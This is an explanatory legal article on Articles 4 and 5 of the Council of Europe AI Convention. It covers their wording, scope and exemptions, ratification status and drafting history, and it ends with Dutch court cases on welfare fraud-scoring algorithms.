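# Articles 4 and 5 of the Council of Europe AI Convention: human rights, democracy and the rule of law

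## What do Articles 4 and 5 say, and whom do they bind?

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty on how states should govern AI. It is number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series and opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a Strasbourg-based association of 46 states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, and its members include all 27 EU states as well as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its members. It works largely through treaties, which bind only those that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 (ECHR), which the European Court of Human Rights applies.

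The Council of Europe (2026) describes the Convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad duties and principles and leaves states wide choice in how to carry them out. Chapter II, headed "General obligations", consists of Article 4, on human rights, and Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law. Both place their duties on "each Party", meaning a state, or the EU, that has ratified the Convention and for which it is in force. One that has only signed is a signatory. As of December 2026, the Convention has signatories but no Parties.

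### The wording of the two articles

The Council of Europe (2024) published the signed text in English and French, and both versions have equal authority. Article 4 is a single sentence that requires each Party to "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "are consistent with obligations to protect human rights" found "in applicable international law and in its domestic law". It relies on the human rights law that already binds each Party instead of listing rights, so the obligations differ from one Party to the next. For example, the ECHR binds Norway but not Canada.

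Article 5(1) says each Party must have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine "the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions and processes", including the separation of powers, respect for judicial independence and access to justice. Under Article 5(2), each Party must also have measures that "seek to protect its democratic processes" in the context of activities within the AI lifecycle. This includes protecting individuals' "fair access to and participation in public debate" and "their ability to freely form opinions".

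Measures under Article 4 must "ensure" a result, whereas measures under Article 5 need only "seek to" ensure or protect one, which reads like a duty to try. The distinction is less sharp in the French version, where Article 4 uses *veiller à ce que*, which is closer to "see to it that", and Article 5(1) uses the stronger verb *garantir* but softens it with *visant à* ("aiming to"). Article 5(1) concerns what people use AI systems for, while Articles 4 and 5(2) cover the whole lifecycle. Article 5(2) protects a Party's own democratic processes ("its"), but Article 5(1) has no such possessive, so on its face it could also cover an AI system that someone uses from one Party's territory against an election in another country.

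### Four terms on which both articles depend

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These can be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, and they can affect either the physical world or a virtual one. The negotiators took this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised it in November 2023. The Explanatory Report, a commentary published alongside the Convention (Council of Europe, 2024), gives their reasons. It helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. The drafters wanted a broad definition that would still exclude simpler software that follows only rules written by people. The definition would thus exclude a benefits calculator in which officials typed in every rule, but include a model that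 learned from past cases to score claimants for fraud. Parties may make the definition more precise in their own law but may not narrow its scope.

The Convention does not define the lifecycle. According to the Explanatory Report, it runs from a system's design to its retirement, no matter who does the work. The drafters give eight examples:

- planning and design
- data collection and processing
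- development, including the fine-tuning of existing models
- testing, verification and validation
- supply
- deployment
- operation and monitoring
- retirement

The drafters left the list open on purpose because the stages depend on the technology and may change. Under Article 4, a Party therefore cannot wait until a system is in use to act. If a developer's choice of training data makes a hiring model discriminatory, the relevant activity has taken place before any employer buys the product.

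The Convention's standard formula, "adopt or maintain", is relaxed because a Party can either pass new laws or rely on laws it had before it joined. The Explanatory Report treats either route as potentially sufficient. It says measures may include legislation, administrative guidance, circulars, court decisions, and agreements with industry that support self-regulation. A government might therefore review its data protection and discrimination law, conclude that both already cover AI well enough, and change nothing. Whether that conclusion is right depends on what Article 4 requires of existing law.

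Article 1(2) adds that measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to "the severity and probability" of adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A Party should therefore demand more where AI could do more harm or is more likely to do harm. Each Party makes this assessment for itself and decides how to balance the competing interests in a given field. The wording alone seems insufficient to establish a breach of Article 4 or 5 without an examination of the Party's law and its reasons for thinking that law adequate.

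### Public authorities, companies and the exemptions

Article 3 sets out whose activities Articles 4 and 5 cover. It first limits the Convention to activities in an AI system's lifecycle that "have the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Software that sharpens holiday photographs, for example, will rarely meet this threshold.

Under Article 3(1)(a), each Party "shall apply this Convention" to what public authorities do with AI and to what private actors do on their behalf. In the Explanatory Report, "public authority" covers every entity of public law, from supranational bodies to municipalities, as well as private persons who exercise official powers. Private actors working under a public contract are covered too. A company that runs a fraud-detection model for a welfare ministry is therefore in the same position as the ministry, and the state cannot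 avoid Articles 4 and 5 by outsourcing.

The rule for all other private actors is much looser and came out of the hardest dispute in the negotiations. Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" from their activities in a way that fits the Convention's object and purpose. A Party can either apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to these actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Since Articles 4 and 5 make up Chapter II, this choice determines whether they apply to, say, a social media platform or an AI developer with no government contract.

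A Party that opts for "other appropriate measures" still has a binding duty. The Explanatory Report says that merely acknowledging a risk does not amount to addressing it. But it also allows for voluntary measures, so a government could in principle point to an industry code. Under Article 3, a Party may not use its choice to limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties may amend their declarations at any time. The drafters expected governments that start with other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, but nothing in the text stops a Party from moving in the opposite direction.

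Only three signatories have made their choice public so far. Their declarations appear in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. When it signed, Norway declared without qualification that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine declared in May 2025 that it will instead take "other appropriate measures", but did not specify which. On ratifying, the EU declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the market, make them available or use them in the EU. It will do so by implementing the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it adds that other EU laws "may also apply".

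The EU's declaration resembles Norway's, but Norway accepted the Convention's obligations for private actors as they stand, while the EU tied them to one of its own laws. The EU's declaration lists activities in the terms of product regulation (placing on the market, making available, using). It does not mention earlier stages of the lifecycle, such as design and data collection, so these are covered only to the extent that the AI Act or another EU law regulates them. The remaining signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, have not made declarations and are entitled to wait until they ratify.

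Article 3 then removes three kinds of activity from the Convention, on quite different terms.

*National security.* A Party "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. These activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the Party's own "democratic institutions and processes". The exception depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so it covers companies as well as intelligence services. According to the Explanatory Report, the Convention still applies to dual-use systems insofar as they serve purposes other than national security, and to ordinary law enforcement as long as national security interests are not at stake. A police force that uses facial recognition to find burglars therefore cannot rely on the exception.

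The Convention does not apply to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, however, that system should in principle comply with the Convention, and the drafters expressly extended this to its design and development.

Article 3(4) unconditionally excludes national defence from the Convention. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's remit. Articles 4 and 5 therefore do not apply to military AI, though other international law still does.

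### Who checks compliance

Chapter VII of the Convention provides for only light supervision (Council of Europe, 2024). Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. The report covers what the Party has done about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1). On that wording, a Party need not report on activities it has placed under the national security exception.

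The Conference consists of representatives of the Parties. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe convenes it "whenever necessary", and must do so if the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, or a majority of the Parties requests it. The Conference can discuss problems, propose amendments and recommend how to interpret the treaty. For example, it could suggest a common understanding of "democratic processes" in Article 5. Its recommendations do not bind the Parties, but according to the Explanatory Report, the Parties should take them into account in good faith.

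More of the responsibility for oversight falls to each Party. Article 26 requires every Party to set up or designate at least one mechanism to oversee compliance. The mechanism must work "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources it needs. An existing data protection authority or human rights institution could fill this role. The drafters also accepted oversight functions inside government departments, if they are sufficiently separate from the officials they supervise. This is a loose standard of independence, and much will depend on how seriously each government takes it.

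If two Parties disagree about what the Convention means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. They may ask the Conference for consultative help, but only if both agree. The Convention has no court of its own and no international body to which individuals can complain. Article 14 requires each Party to provide domestic remedies for human rights violations that result from AI activities, but only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". Someone harmed by an AI system in a state that belongs to the ECHR may still go to the European Court of Human Rights after exhausting the national courts, but that court would apply the ECHR, not Articles 4 and 5.

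Individuals and companies also cannot count on the Convention to settle disputes between themselves. In *No Swiss AI Act*, the Swiss law firm Bär & Karrer reads the treaty as not self-executing, meaning that it does not bind private parties directly or give them legal claims, and that Switzerland will have to change its own law to give effect to parts of it. Other legal systems may treat treaties differently, but the Convention's wording supports this reading, since nearly every operative sentence begins with "Each Party shall".

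### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. Three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month.

The Convention is not in force as of December 2026. In late October, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced this ratification on 15 May 2026, at a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău. Even if four more ratifications had followed the day after the October listing, the waiting period would have delayed entry into force until February 2027. No signatory had ratified by November 2025, so the websites that give that month as the starting date are wrong. Until the Convention enters into force, Articles 4 and 5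 bind nobody. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat a treaty's object and purpose, but that duty is much weaker than any in Chapter II.

The Convention has 21 signatories. Fifteen are member states of the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed from outside the Council. The EU has also signed, but France, Germany, Italy, Poland and its other member states have not signed individually.

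In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the ministers of the EU's member states approved the Convention on the EU's behalf. The decision asserts that the EU has exclusive competence to conclude the Convention, and so "only the Union should become a party". Under the EU treaties, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. The Convention coincides "to a large extent" with the AI Act, which together with other EU laws already regulates the field. The European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026) records that Parliament had consented in March, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions.

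Once the Convention is in force, its obligations will still bind the 27 member states, because agreements that the EU concludes bind its members under EU law. Article 3 of the decision provides for implementation "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. For Article 5 of the Convention, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) cites the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and a regulation on political advertising with a specific transparency rule for AI. EU members will continue to apply EU rules among themselves, as Article 27(2) of the Convention allows. National security remains the responsibility of the individual states, and the Commission is not to discuss it in the Conference of the Parties.

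The member states could still join the Convention in one case. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference, one for each member state, and the Conference has to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. If the other Parties refuse the 27 votes, the Council of the European Union says the Commission should propose that the member states be allowed to accede alongside the EU. This can only happen after the Convention enters into force, because the Conference won't exist until then.

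The EU's position makes the threshold harder to reach for now. The EU counts towards the five ratifications but not towards the three required from Council of Europe member states, because it is not a member state. Because the EU's 27 members are not ratifying the convention themselves, those three must come from the other 19 member states. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, so three ratifications are achievable, though not all of these states are moving quickly. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify, but *Artificial intelligence*, a web page of the Swiss communications office (OFCOM), gives spring 2027 as the date for the public consultation on the implementing law.

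The United Kingdom and the United States both signed on the first day. Neither has ratified, and the Dutch database shows no declaration or withdrawal from either. A British ratification would count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, but an American one would count only towards the total of five. An American ratification might also come with a limit on what Articles 4 and 5 cover. The Convention permits only one reservation, which is for federal states. Under it, the Convention would still bind the central government, but in matters that belong to the constituent states, the federal authorities would only have to inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act. In the United States the states run the elections, so much of what Article 5 is meant to protect could fall under this weaker obligation.

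## How did the negotiators arrive at this wording?

The Convention goes back to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Four months later it set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do the work, and CAHAI adopted its Feasibility Study in December 2020.

In that study the Council of Europe committee, CAHAI, found that human rights treaties already covered AI, because they apply whatever technology a state uses. But the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case about an AI system, and most texts written specifically for AI were non-binding ethics guidelines. Two consultants reviewed 116 such documents for CAHAI and found broad agreement on general principles but sharp disagreement about what to do in practice.

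CAHAI therefore saw gaps in the law. One was that existing rights are so broad that people may struggle to apply them to AI, so CAHAI suggested spelling them out. For example, the right to a fair trial could include a right to examine and challenge evidence based on an AI system, and the ban on discrimination could include a duty to check systems for bias. Another was that no binding rule expressly guaranteed principles such as human oversight, technical robustness and transparency, whether or not a system uses personal data. Chapter III of the Convention includes several of these principles. Article 4 does little about the first gap because it refers back to the same general rights.

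The study compared a framework convention with an ordinary convention, which would impose more concrete obligations and could give rights to individuals. According to the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, CAHAI thought a framework convention would make states more willing to commit, and would avoid detailed rules that might be premature and rigid rules that might hold back innovation. The willingness of states probably mattered most, because CAHAI also wanted countries outside Europe to join.

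CAHAI's last paper, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2021 and contains the beginnings of both articles. On human rights, CAHAI warned against duplicating or fragmenting existing law, and recommended new wording only where existing standards could not protect people well enough. On democracy, it wanted the treaty's drafters to consider how AI shapes public opinion, but thought separate instruments could deal with micro-targeting and deepfakes. It also recommended that the treaty cover both public and private actors.

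### The closed drafting group

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over from CAHAI and held ten plenary meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) lists the participants: the member states, the EU, observer states such as Japan, and six other countries (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). Other Council bodies, international organisations, companies and civil society groups also sent representatives.

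In September 2022 the European Commission asked for more time to align the treaty with the EU's AI Act. According to Global Partners Digital (2022), an NGO that observed the CAI, the request effectively barred EU members from negotiating as individual states. In November the Commission received a mandate to negotiate for the EU.

Most of the bargaining took place in a drafting group open only to potential Parties. According to *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, which relies on a report by the news outlet Euractiv, the United States asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. The CAI took no formal decision on the proposal, but the Council's secretariat recorded it in the minutes as if it had been agreed. Euractiv's anonymous sources said the secretariat gave in to American pressure because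 it wanted the United States to sign.

The CAI's Chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality in February 2023, after leaks from the committee. He argued that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public, and that the CAI could ensure transparency in other ways. Stoyanova points out that the Council has long worked like this. In 1965 the Committee of Ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory work on its treaties, and agreed to publish explanatory reports that would not reveal who had argued for what.

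The leaks gave some support to Schneider's argument, but the closed group had drawbacks. Observers could comment on drafts and speak in plenary, yet Ævarsdóttir reports that some of the final compromises reached the plenary too late for meaningful debate. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council director who had pushed for a stronger treaty, also criticised the move away from the open process that CAHAI had envisaged.

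### Five drafts

The Chair proposed the first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It was a restricted document, which Statewatch put online. With the secretariat's help, he then prepared the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and, in July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the July text, an asterisk marks proposals that the committee had not yet discussed, including both of the articles that became Articles 4 and 5.

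The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) contains the results of the CAI's second reading. The CAI finished its work in March 2024 and sent the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) to the Committee of Ministers. The ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, without changing the substance of either article.

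| Draft | Human rights (now Article 4) | Democracy and the rule of law (now Article 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, June 2022 | Public-sector AI needs a legal basis and prior consideration of necessity and proportionality | No separate article |
| Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 | Public-sector AI must be "fully compatible" with human rights; any interference must be lawful and necessary | Three articles: 7 (institutions), 9 (free decisions), 10 (public debate) |
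| Consolidated Working Draft, July 2023 | "Necessary measures to ensure" that all AI activities are "compatible"; no tests | One article; "necessary measures"; freedom from "undue influence or manipulation" |
| Second-reading draft, December 2023 | "Adopt or maintain measures to ensure"; still "compatible" | "Measures that seek to ensure"; manipulation in brackets |
| Final text, March to May 2024 | "Consistent" replaces "compatible" | "Seek to ensure" stays; ability to "freely form opinions" |

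### Article 4 and the lost tests

Article 6(2) of the Zero Draft would have applied to all public-sector AI, however trivial. A welfare office that wanted to use a fraud-detection model, for example, would have needed an appropriate legal basis and would have had to consider beforehand whether the system was necessary and proportionate.

The Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another restricted document that Statewatch published, records two objections to Article 6(2). Japan listed the article among provisions that it thought too ambitious and hard to implement. Microsoft argued that the rule would catch ordinary features of email and spreadsheet programs, and suggested limiting it to systems that inform actions or decisions affecting human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

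The Revised Zero Draft moved partway toward Microsoft's position. Article 5 covered only AI that "substantially" informed a public authority's decisions. But it kept a strict test for those systems, in language familiar from the ECHR. Any interference with human rights had to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate public interest and be "necessary in a democratic society". The duty to assess necessity and proportionality in advance remained only in Article 7 and would have covered few systems, since it applied only to AI used in drafting or revising laws and policies on the respective roles of the executive, the judiciary and other democratic institutions.

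By July 2023 neither article contained the tests. They had remained after the objections of September 2022, so those objections alone cannot explain the deletion. The new human rights article was also broader than its predecessor, covering "all activities" in the design, development, use and decommissioning of AI instead of particular uses. A necessity test would have been hard to apply to every such activity, which may be one reason the Chair left it out.

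The deletion had less effect than it might appear in states bound by the ECHR, which already requires them to justify interferences with rights such as privacy. Article 4 refers to existing obligations of this kind. The greater loss was the duty of public authorities to ask whether they need a system at all before deploying it. Article 16 of the final draft requires measures to assess and mitigate risks, but an authority could assess a system's risks thoroughly without asking that question.

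The later changes to Article 4 were smaller. In December, "take the necessary measures" became "adopt or maintain measures", which made it clearer that existing law could suffice. In March 2024, "compatible" became "consistent". No published document gives a reason, but Article 1 had used "fully consistent" since the Zero Draft, so the drafters may have just wanted the wording to match. The two words are close in ordinary English, and it is hard to think of an AI system for which the choice between them would change the outcome.

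### How three articles became Article 5

In January 2023, what became Article 5 was still spread across three provisions in two chapters of the Revised Zero Draft. Article 7 required states to preserve the integrity of democratic institutions and ensure respect for the rule of law. Article 9 protected people's ability to reach informed decisions free from undue influence and manipulation, and Article 10 protected their "equal and fair access to public debate".

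Outside bodies appear to have had considerable influence on the wording. In comments on the Zero Draft, the Council's European Committee on Democracy and Governance (CDDG) warned about micro-targeting, bots and disinformation in elections and asked for explicit protection against manipulation. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), which represents independent public watchdogs, proposed a rule on equal and fair access to public debate. Article 10 repeats ENNHRI's wording almost exactly, except that "shall ensure" became "shall take the necessary measures to ensure".

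The Chair merged the three articles in July 2023. One paragraph of the new article protected institutions. The other combined freedom from manipulation with access to public debate, and linked both to freedom of expression, assembly and opinion.

In the Council of Europe's *Comments of the CDDG on the consolidated working draft* (2023), the CDDG objected that democracy and the rule of law are different concepts and need separate articles, and it proposed text for each. Its democracy article named free and fair elections and kept the protection against interference with opinions, with "or manipulation" in parentheses. Its rule-of-law article would have barred officials from defending a decision solely by pointing to an AI system's results, and would have given people a right of appeal to an independent tribunal. The CDDG obtained neither a second article nor a mention of elections, but the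 December draft added "access to justice" to the list in Article 5(1), which is the closest the text comes to the proposed right of appeal.

The December draft also replaced "necessary measures to ensure" in Article 5(1) with "measures that seek to ensure". Article 4 kept "to ensure" in the same reading, and negotiators were still arguing over the weaker phrase in the articles on accountability and privacy, where it appears in brackets. In the March text those two articles have "to ensure", while Article 5 keeps "seek to". The drafters therefore appear to have deliberately kept the weaker wording for democracy.

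The negotiators had more trouble agreeing on manipulation. In December, the draft treaty had square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around the whole phrase about decisions free from undue influence or manipulation. The brackets also contained a narrower alternative, "harmful and malicious external" influence. That wording might not have covered a domestic party that used AI to mislead its own voters, since its influence is arguably not external.

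The March text contains neither version. It refers instead to individuals' "ability to freely form opinions", which resembles CAHAI's earlier reference to the freedom to form and hold opinions. Two smaller changes narrowed the paragraph's scope. "Equal" access to debate became "fair" access in December, and in March the text began to refer to a Party's protection of "its" democratic processes.

### The dispute over private actors

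The Zero Drafts followed CAHAI on private actors. Statewatch wrote that the first one covered only the public sector, but Article 4(1) of the Zero Draft applied to AI activities "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". That phrase disappeared in July 2023, and by December the negotiators had three options in front of them:

- Option A applied the treaty to all relevant AI activities, without distinguishing between public and private actors.
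- Option B applied it to public authorities and those acting for them, and required only "appropriate steps" for private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but let states address private-sector risks "progressively".

Ævarsdóttir supported Option A. She reports that some states would not accept it, and that new proposals before the last plenary would have let them opt out of covering private companies. She could have accepted an opt-out under strict conditions, because full coverage would still have been the default. The drafting group instead chose the present system, in which each Party declares how it will deal with private actors. She called this "à la carte". As part of the same compromise, Parties must report on what they do about the private sector.

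She does not name the states that resisted, but much of the circumstantial evidence points to the United States. Campaigners wrote to Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, that if the United States feared a conflict with its own law, it should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards. Statewatch noted that Britain, unlike several other delegations, did not call in its comments for the treaty to cover the private sector, and thought this seemed to match the American position.

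### The last requests for changes

When the CAI finished in March 2024, ENNHRI welcomed the references to human dignity, public consultation and the possibility of lodging complaints. It criticised the unequal treatment of companies, the national security exemption and vague phrases such as "seek to ensure". The Conference of INGOs, which represents NGOs at the Council, asked for "ensure" instead of that phrase in Article 5(1). The Council's Commissioner for Human Rights wanted any exemption from the treaty to be based on law, necessary and proportionate, much like the test the Revised Zero Draft had applied to public authorities.

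Ævarsdóttir agreed that "seek to ensure" was a problem and saw no reason to protect democracy less firmly than human rights, but she did not propose changing the phrase in her draft opinion for the Assembly. She asked to add "free and fair elections" to Article 5(1), narrow the national security clause and delete the defence exclusion. She left the rule on private actors alone because she thought it unrealistic to reopen the negotiations. The ministers adopted the treaty without any of the three changes she wanted. The Explanatory Report does mention elections, as an example of what AI may threaten.

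### What the drafts can prove

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties determines how much weight the negotiating history has. Article 31 requires interpreters to start with the text, reading it in good faith and giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. They may also take account of other relevant international law that applies between the parties. Article 32 allows them to use supplementary means, including preparatory work and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty. They can use these to confirm a reading, or to settle the meaning if applying Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

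Stoyanova classes the drafts and the Feasibility Study as supplementary means of interpretation. Because the negotiators agreed the Explanatory Report together with the treaty, she thinks it can count either as a supplementary means or as part of the context under Article 31, which would give it more weight. The choice matters little for vague terms such as "democratic processes", because an interpreter could consult the report either way. If the report conflicts with the treaty's plain words, the treaty's words should prevail.

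The July 2023 articles were the Chair's proposals, so the removal of the necessity test reflects his choice of what to propose and does not by itself show that states rejected the test. The December text is better evidence of the negotiators' views because it followed a reading by the committee. It shows that they disagreed about "manipulation", but not who objected or why. Some may have thought the word too broad, and others that freedom of opinion already covered it.

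Outsiders cannot settle such questions, because the preparatory works, including states' positions, are not open to the public, as the CAI's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025. Governments that took part in the negotiations presumably have their own notes, so in a dispute about Article 5 they may know why a word was dropped. A country that joins later would have to rely on the published drafts and the Explanatory Report.

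## What must a state do under Article 4?

Article 4 gives people no new rights. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report says the Convention is intended to help states carry out their existing human rights obligations as AI raises new problems, not to create new human rights or obligations or undermine existing ones. CAHAI had found that human rights law already covered AI, so most of the argument about Article 4 is over what changes for a state that joins the Convention.

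### The obligations each Party already has

International human rights law requires states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. To respect them, a government must not, for example, run an unlawful surveillance system. To protect them, it must take reasonable steps against abuses by private parties, such as an employer whose hiring model discriminates. To fulfil them, it may have to provide services, such as a benefits office for people who cannot use an automated system.

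The drafters list 25 instruments that may bind the states that negotiated the Convention, including eight from the United Nations and seven from outside Europe. Joining the Convention does not make a state a party to any of them. For a state bound by the ECHR, Article 4 brings in decades of case law from the European Court of Human Rights. Canada and Japan are not subject to a regional human rights court, so their obligations come mainly from UN treaties and their own law. Both have ratified the UN covenant that includes a right to social security, but the United States has not. If an algorithm wrongly stopped someone's benefits, that covenant would matter under Article 4 in Canada and Japan but not in the United States.

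Article 4 also refers to each Party's domestic law, which typically means its constitution, its statutes and the bodies that enforce them. Domestic law can raise the standard but cannot lower it. The drafters added that it does not exempt a Party from its international obligations, so if a scoring system breaches a treaty, the government cannot defend the system by pointing to a statute that authorises it.

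A state still has these obligations if it does not join the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for officials, explains that the ECHR and the European Social Charter, a treaty on social and economic rights, still apply to AI in member states that do not join. They also apply in areas that the Convention leaves out.

### Taking stock of existing law

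The most concrete instruction on Article 4 is in the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, not the article itself. According to the report, each Party must review its human rights obligations, laws and institutions, and make sure they are "sufficient and effective to respond to the evolving artificial intelligence landscape". The government should begin with the risks in a given context, including imbalances of power that could worsen existing inequalities. If it finds a weakness, it can clarify the law, enforce it better, make remedies easier to use, or pass new laws.

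The word "effective" makes the drafters' instruction demanding. Suppose a country's discrimination law covers hiring algorithms in principle, but employers need not tell applicants that a model rejected them. Hardly any applicants could bring a case, because they wouldn't know they had one. To follow the instruction, a government would have to deal with this, perhaps by requiring employers to disclose their use of a model. The instruction also refers to an "evolving" landscape, so one review on joining would probably not be enough, although the drafters set no interval for further reviews.

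It is hard to see how a state could "ensure" that AI activities are consistent with its obligations without checking whether its law is adequate. A government could object that Article 4 never mentions taking stock and that the Explanatory Report is not an authoritative interpretation, but this objection is weak.

### Result or means?

In their commentary on Article 4, the drafters wrote that states may choose how to implement their international obligations as long as the result conforms with them. They called this "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". An obligation of result requires a state to achieve a stated outcome, such as setting up a supervisory authority, by whatever route it chooses. An obligation of means requires proper efforts but doesn't guarantee the outcome. A duty to combat online fraud is usually an obligation of means, because fraud may persist however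 hard the police work.

Stoyanova replies that this cannot be right if the result is meant to be the prevention of harm. People are often harmed in activities that states regulate, and harm alone never establishes a breach of human rights law. States have positive obligations, which are duties to actively protect people, including against private companies. To judge whether a state has met them, courts consider what the authorities knew or should have known about the risk, whether available measures could have prevented or reduced it, and whether it was reasonable to expect those measures.

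A state is not in breach of Article 4 merely because a bank's credit model rejects women more often than men with the same finances. The case against the state would be strong if its regulator had received credible complaints for two years, had the power to inspect the model and did nothing, but weak if no test available at the time could have revealed the flaw. Even a measure that would have worked may be unreasonable, for instance because it would expose every customer's personal data.

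Stoyanova accepts that a duty to regulate can be an obligation of result, since a state either has rules or does not. But states decide what the rules contain, so she does not find the label very helpful. She infers that the drafters were unsure how demanding the obligations should be, or could not agree.

One reading avoids much of this difficulty. The drafters' sentence follows a passage about bringing domestic law into line with international law, so the result they had in mind may be conformity with that law rather than the absence of harm. If the underlying obligation requires only reasonable supervision of banks, a state that supervises them reasonably has achieved the result, even if one bank discriminates. This seems the better reading, but it makes the label less important, because whether a state has complied with Article 4 still depends on what the underlying right requires.

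Stoyanova also objects that Article 4 does not spell out what those rights mean for AI, although CAHAI had wanted it to. She doubts that human rights law is yet detailed enough to make this unnecessary. Causation is one of the unsettled points. If a caseworker sees a high risk score and then refuses a claim, it may be unclear how far the score contributed. Scholars also disagree about whether human rights law is well equipped to deal with AI.

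The best defence of Article 4 is that a framework convention is supposed to leave such details open. Stoyanova herself does not think abstract obligations are necessarily weaker. She compares the Convention with the EU AI Act, which puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system used in a sensitive area such as asylum can fall outside that category if, for example, it performs only a preparatory task. Article 4 has no such exception. Still, flexibility is a better reason to let states choose their measures than to give them so little guidance on what those measures must achieve.

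### A worked example: scoring welfare claimants for fraud

A welfare ministry might want a model that scores claimants for fraud risk, so that inspectors know whom to investigate. The Dutch government had such a system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI). It used data on people's employment, benefits, education and housing to predict benefit or tax fraud, according to The Logic's *Dutch court rules AI welfare fraud-detection system violates human rights*.

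In an ECHR state, the main right at stake is respect for private life, under Article 8 of the ECHR. A court first asks whether the state has interfered with that right. Combining personal data from several agencies to look for suspects clearly interferes with it. The state must then show that the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary, which includes a fair balance between the aim and the intrusion. The Revised Zero Draft had included this test, taken from the ECHR.

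In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so people could hardly check how the system had treated them. The Council of Europe's *Table of domestic caselaw based on the responses received on the questionnaire* (2025) notes that the judges did not address the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, which the case also raised.

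The judges drew on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), an older European Court of Human Rights case about police DNA databases. The Court held in that case that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Court's staff, opens with this passage.

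The same ministry would also have to consider discrimination. The Council of Europe table includes two more Dutch examples:

- The tax authority used nationality as an indicator in a model that looked for fraudulent childcare benefit claims. The data protection authority found this discriminatory because it had no objective justification.
- The student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to find students who might be falsely claiming to live away from home. A district court found that it disproportionately selected students from certain backgrounds without sufficient justification. The court excluded the evidence obtained this way and required DUO to stop using the system.

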